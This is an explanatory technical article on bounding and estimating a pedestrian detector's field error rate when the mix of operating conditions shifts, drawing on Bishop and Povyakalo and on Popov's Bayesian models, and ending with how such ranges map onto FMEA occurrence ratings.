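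For the detector, the bound is 19% × 9.5% = 1.8 percentage points, but the actual difference is 0.55 points (1.24% versus 1.79%). The bound assumes the worst case, in which all 19 points move from dry days to rainy nights. Most of the gain actually went to dry nights, and almost half of the loss came from rainy days. The average error rate was 4.1% in the share gained and 1.2% in the share lost, and 19% of that difference is 0.55 points. An engineer who knew only the test result and the distance would have to allow for a field error rate of up to 3.0%.

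A smaller bound would be too low for some changes of the same size. For example, if five points move from dry days to rainy nights, the actual increase equals the bound, 0.475 points. However, the bound is often too wide to use because real changes rarely take this form.

Dividing the cells more finely makes the bound even wider. The previous section split rainy nights into light rain, with a 6.7% error rate, and heavy rain, with 40%. The distance between test and use remains 19%, but the bound rises to 7.5 points, while the actual difference is 1.05 points. If every image were its own cell, each error rate would be 0% or 100%, and the bound would equal the distance.

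The bound is more useful for small changes. If this month's mix of the original four cells differs from last month's by 2%, the detector's error rate can't have changed by more than 0.19 points, provided the rate within each cell stayed the same. The company can measure the change in mix from timestamps and rain sensors, without labelling any images.

### A confidence bound for a different profile

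The bounds so far take the cells' error rates as known. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a limit for failure-free tests that also allows for uncertainty in those rates. They write about nuclear plant protection systems, which must shut down the reactor in an emergency. Engineers tested the one at Britain's Sizewell B station with 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand.

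Since the limit is proportional to the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its number of tests, Bishop and Povyakalo can express the effect of a changed profile as a scale factor:

scale factor = the largest value of (share in use / share in test)

This factor multiplies the limit that would hold if the profiles matched. If the pedestrian detector had missed nobody in its 10,000 encounters, that limit would be 0.03%. Rainy nights made up 2% of the test, so if they make up 10% of use, the scale factor is 5 and the limit is 0.15%. The test then counts as only 2,000 encounters, made up of all 200 from rainy nights and enough from the other cells to match the mix in use.

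The formula relies on three demanding assumptions: tests are independent, someone recognises every failure, and each demand belongs to exactly one class. It is also a conservative approximation, and it overestimates most when the worst class has few tests. In the earlier example of 3,000 tests, where the worst class had only six, the formula gives 5.1% and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. An older formula that Bishop and Povyakalo criticise gives 0.2%, about a twentieth of the exact figure.

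Extra tests can protect a claim against profile changes in advance. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes in the example would keep the limit at 0.1% as long as no class grew by more than ten percentage points. If engineers know only that no class will exceed some share, each class needs

number of tests = 3 × largest possible share / required limit

A limit of 0.1% requires 300 tests per class if no class can exceed 10% of use, and 3,000 per class if one class could make up all of it. In the second case, the engineers must test each class as though it were the only one.

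*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a reliability bound for changes in how often each segment of a program's code runs, and in some cases gives a limit that holds for any profile. That approach doesn't suit most neural networks, because they carry out the same operations on every image. The corresponding limit for the detector is its error rate in the worst cell, so it can't miss more than 10% of pedestrians, whatever the mix of the four cells.

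### Learning the profile and the error rates separately

*Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) gives the profile a probability distribution and revises it as data arrive, whereas a worst case ignores how likely each profile is. The paper considers both a real profile that differs from the one in testing and a profile that keeps changing. Pietrantuono and colleagues tried the method on invented examples and real web services.

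Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies the same model to vehicles. The shares of the driving conditions follow a Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter for each condition, which works much like a count of miles already driven in that condition. The accident rate in each condition follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of miles with and without an accident. New data add to these counts.

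His example, also invented, has five conditions. The worst initially makes up 10% of driving and has an expected 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in the worst condition. Its expected accident rate falls to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but its expected share of driving rises to 22.8%.

Combining the expected shares and rates for all five conditions gives 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles before the drive and 2.45 after it. If the shares had stayed the same, the accident-free miles would have lowered the figure to 1.95. A simpler model that treats all miles alike can't account for the change in conditions. It raises the probability that the true rate is at most 2 per 1,000 from 41% to 56%, while Popov's model lowers it to 36%.

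The result depends heavily on how much weight the starting profile gets. Here it counts as only 100 miles, so the 500 new miles supply five sixths of the revised profile. The model also treats every mile as an independent draw, but a car that has just driven a mile in rain will probably drive the next one in rain too. A single wet week could therefore look like a lasting change in climate. Popov suggests modelling how cars move from one condition to another, which would better represent long stretches of the same condition.

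He also assumes that accident rates in different conditions are unrelated, so safe driving in one condition gives no evidence about safety in another, though he acknowledges that the same fault could cause accidents in several. Treating all miles alike goes to the opposite extreme by assuming that a mile on a clear motorway is as informative about safety on a snowy street as a mile driven on that street.

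### Why frequencies are quicker to learn

Every encounter in the field provides information about the profile, but estimating error rates requires observing errors, which are rare. Suppose the pedestrian detector's company logs 1,000 random encounters, or about 100 hours of driving. If about 5% of them occur on rainy nights, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The log would include only about five misses on rainy nights, so the estimated error rate for that cell, about 10%, would have a standard error of 4.2 points.

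The relative uncertainty of the error rate is three times that of the share. Estimating the error rate with the same relative precision as the share would take about 9,500 encounters. The company would also have to check whether the detector was right on each rainy night, whereas counting the nights requires only a clock and a rain sensor.

*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) has each car estimate its profile from its own driving and take the accident rates in each condition from the whole fleet's data. A car can estimate its mix of conditions within weeks but might take years to measure its own error rate in every cell. For example, if a car with the pedestrian detector works mainly at night, with 20% of its encounters on dry days, 2% on rainy days, 65% on dry nights and 13% on rainy nights, its error rate is 3.4%,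 nearly twice the fleet's. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could then warn or withdraw only the cars whose use makes them too dangerous, instead of recalling all of them.

The evidence for this proposal is still theoretical. Popov looked for real data to test it on, but the accident databases he examined from the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

### Seasons, new cities and changing use

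The detector's field error rate can change considerably even when the detector stays the same. The profiles below are invented, but the error rates in the four cells were measured in the test.

| Situation | Day-dry | Day-rain | Night-dry | Night-rain | Field error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole year | 60% | 6% | 29% | 5% | 1.79% |
| Summer half | 72% | 6% | 19% | 3% | 1.35% |
| Winter half | 48% | 6% | 39% | 7% | 2.23% |
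| Wetter city | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 2.35% |
| No service on rainy nights | 63.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% | 0% | 1.36% |
| Night's share rises by half | 44.5% | 4.5% | 43.5% | 7.5% | 2.37% |

Seasonal changes are the easiest to handle because they repeat. A full year of logs averages them out, but a company that measured its profile only in summer would be unprepared for an error rate two thirds higher in winter. Each month should also be compared with the same month a year earlier, so that the usual autumn rise in errors isn't mistaken for a deterioration.

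For a new city, Popov suggests estimating the profile from data on ordinary traffic there and combining it with the fleet's existing accident rates, which allows a forecast before the first car arrives. The method can't provide an accident rate for a condition the fleet has never driven in, such as polar weather for a fleet from a mild climate.

Software updates can change the profile suddenly. If an update stops the service on rainy nights, the error rate falls from 1.79% to 1.36% without an improvement in the detector. An update that extends the service into the early morning could raise the error rate. The company decides on such changes itself, so it can calculate their effect before release.

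Changes in users' behaviour are harder to foresee because they can depend on how well the system works. Passengers who come to trust a robotaxi may start taking it home late at night, and the owner of an automated car may switch the system on most often when tired. The early users' profile would then understate later risk. After a widely reported crash at night, people might avoid using the system in the dark, and the error rate would fall without any change to the detector.

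Old data can also hide a change. Suppose a log has 100,000 encounters, 5% of them on rainy nights, when the share permanently rises to 10%. After another 10,000 encounters, the share in the whole log is only 5.5%. The latest 10,000 alone would show 10%, with a standard error of 0.3 points if the encounters were independent. Popov's model has the same problem if the company keeps adding to its counts without discounting old miles. Using only recent data solves this problem, but the estimate then varies with the seasons and uses fewer encounters.

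### From a range to an occurrence rating

To give the detector an occurrence rating in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team must first convert the detector's error rate per encounter into failures per vehicle. Suppose a car meets 50,000 pedestrians in its life, and one miss in 50,000 leads to the failure the team is rating, such as a collision. The two numbers cancel out, so an error rate of 1.79% means about 18 failures per 1,000 vehicles.

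The rating also depends on how the team divides the causes. Accendo Reliability notes that most FMEA standards attach the rating to the cause of a failure, which helps a team decide which cause to tackle first. A team might therefore give rainy nights their own entry. The table shows the ratings with and without a separate entry, using two rating tables. One comes from the older design-FMEA card described in the first section, and the other from iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, which attributes its figures to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG). Each rate listed in the rating tables counts as the minimum for its rating.

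| Entry | Share of rainy nights | Failures per 1,000 vehicles | Older card | iGrafx |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All misses | 2% | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| All misses | 5% | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| All misses | 10% | 23 | 8 | 6 |
| Rainy nights only | 2% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rainy nights only | 5% | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Rainy nights only | 10% | 10 | 7 | 5 |

For all misses together, the uncertain share changes the rating on the card, where an 8 starts at 20 failures per 1,000. It does not change the rating in iGrafx's table, where a 6 covers rates from 1 in 80 to just under 1 in 20. A rating therefore means little unless the team states which table it used. AIAG (2008) lists changes to the occurrence table among the revisions in the fourth edition of its FMEA manual, so the rating can also depend on the edition.

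The uncertainty affects the separate entry for rainy nights more than the total. The number of failures on rainy nights is proportional to their share, so a fivefold range in the share produces a fivefold range in those failures. The total varies only by a factor of 1.5 because it also includes failures from the other three cells.

Whether a range changes the rating depends on its width and how close it is to a threshold. If one miss in 25,000 led to a collision instead of one in 50,000, the totals would run from 30 to 45 per 1,000, and all of them would be rated 8. The probability that a miss leads to a collision is hard to estimate. If it were one in 500,000, the middle estimate would drop from a 7 to a 4, a much larger change than any in the table, so a team that has only guessed this probability gains little from refining its figures for rain.

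The main argument for reporting a range is that a single score doesn't show how close the decision was. On the card, the rating for all misses changes from 7 to 8 when rainy nights reach 7.2% of encounters. The company can log encounters to find out whether the share is below that threshold. If the true share is 5%, 1,000 independent encounters would usually be enough to show that it is.

A range also makes it harder to present a guess as a measurement. *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (2008) reports that intuitive occurrence ratings for new parts without field data often vary widely between projects and even within the same project. A team that has to state limits for each condition must at least explain where those limits came from.

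The argument against ranges is mostly practical. An FMEA can have hundreds of entries and is meant to rank them. If severity is 9 or 10, occurrence 7 or 8, and detection 5 or 6, their product can be anywhere from 315 to 480, and the ranges for many entries will overlap. Teams may also choose whichever end of the range suits them, which would reintroduce the inconsistency that numerical criteria are meant to remove.

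A reasonable compromise is to enter one score, always chosen by the same rule, and record the range and the nearest threshold beside it. For a severe failure, the cautious rule is to use the upper end of the range, which gives the detector an 8 on the card. If rainy nights stay below 7.2% of encounters in a year of logs, the team can lower the score to 7.
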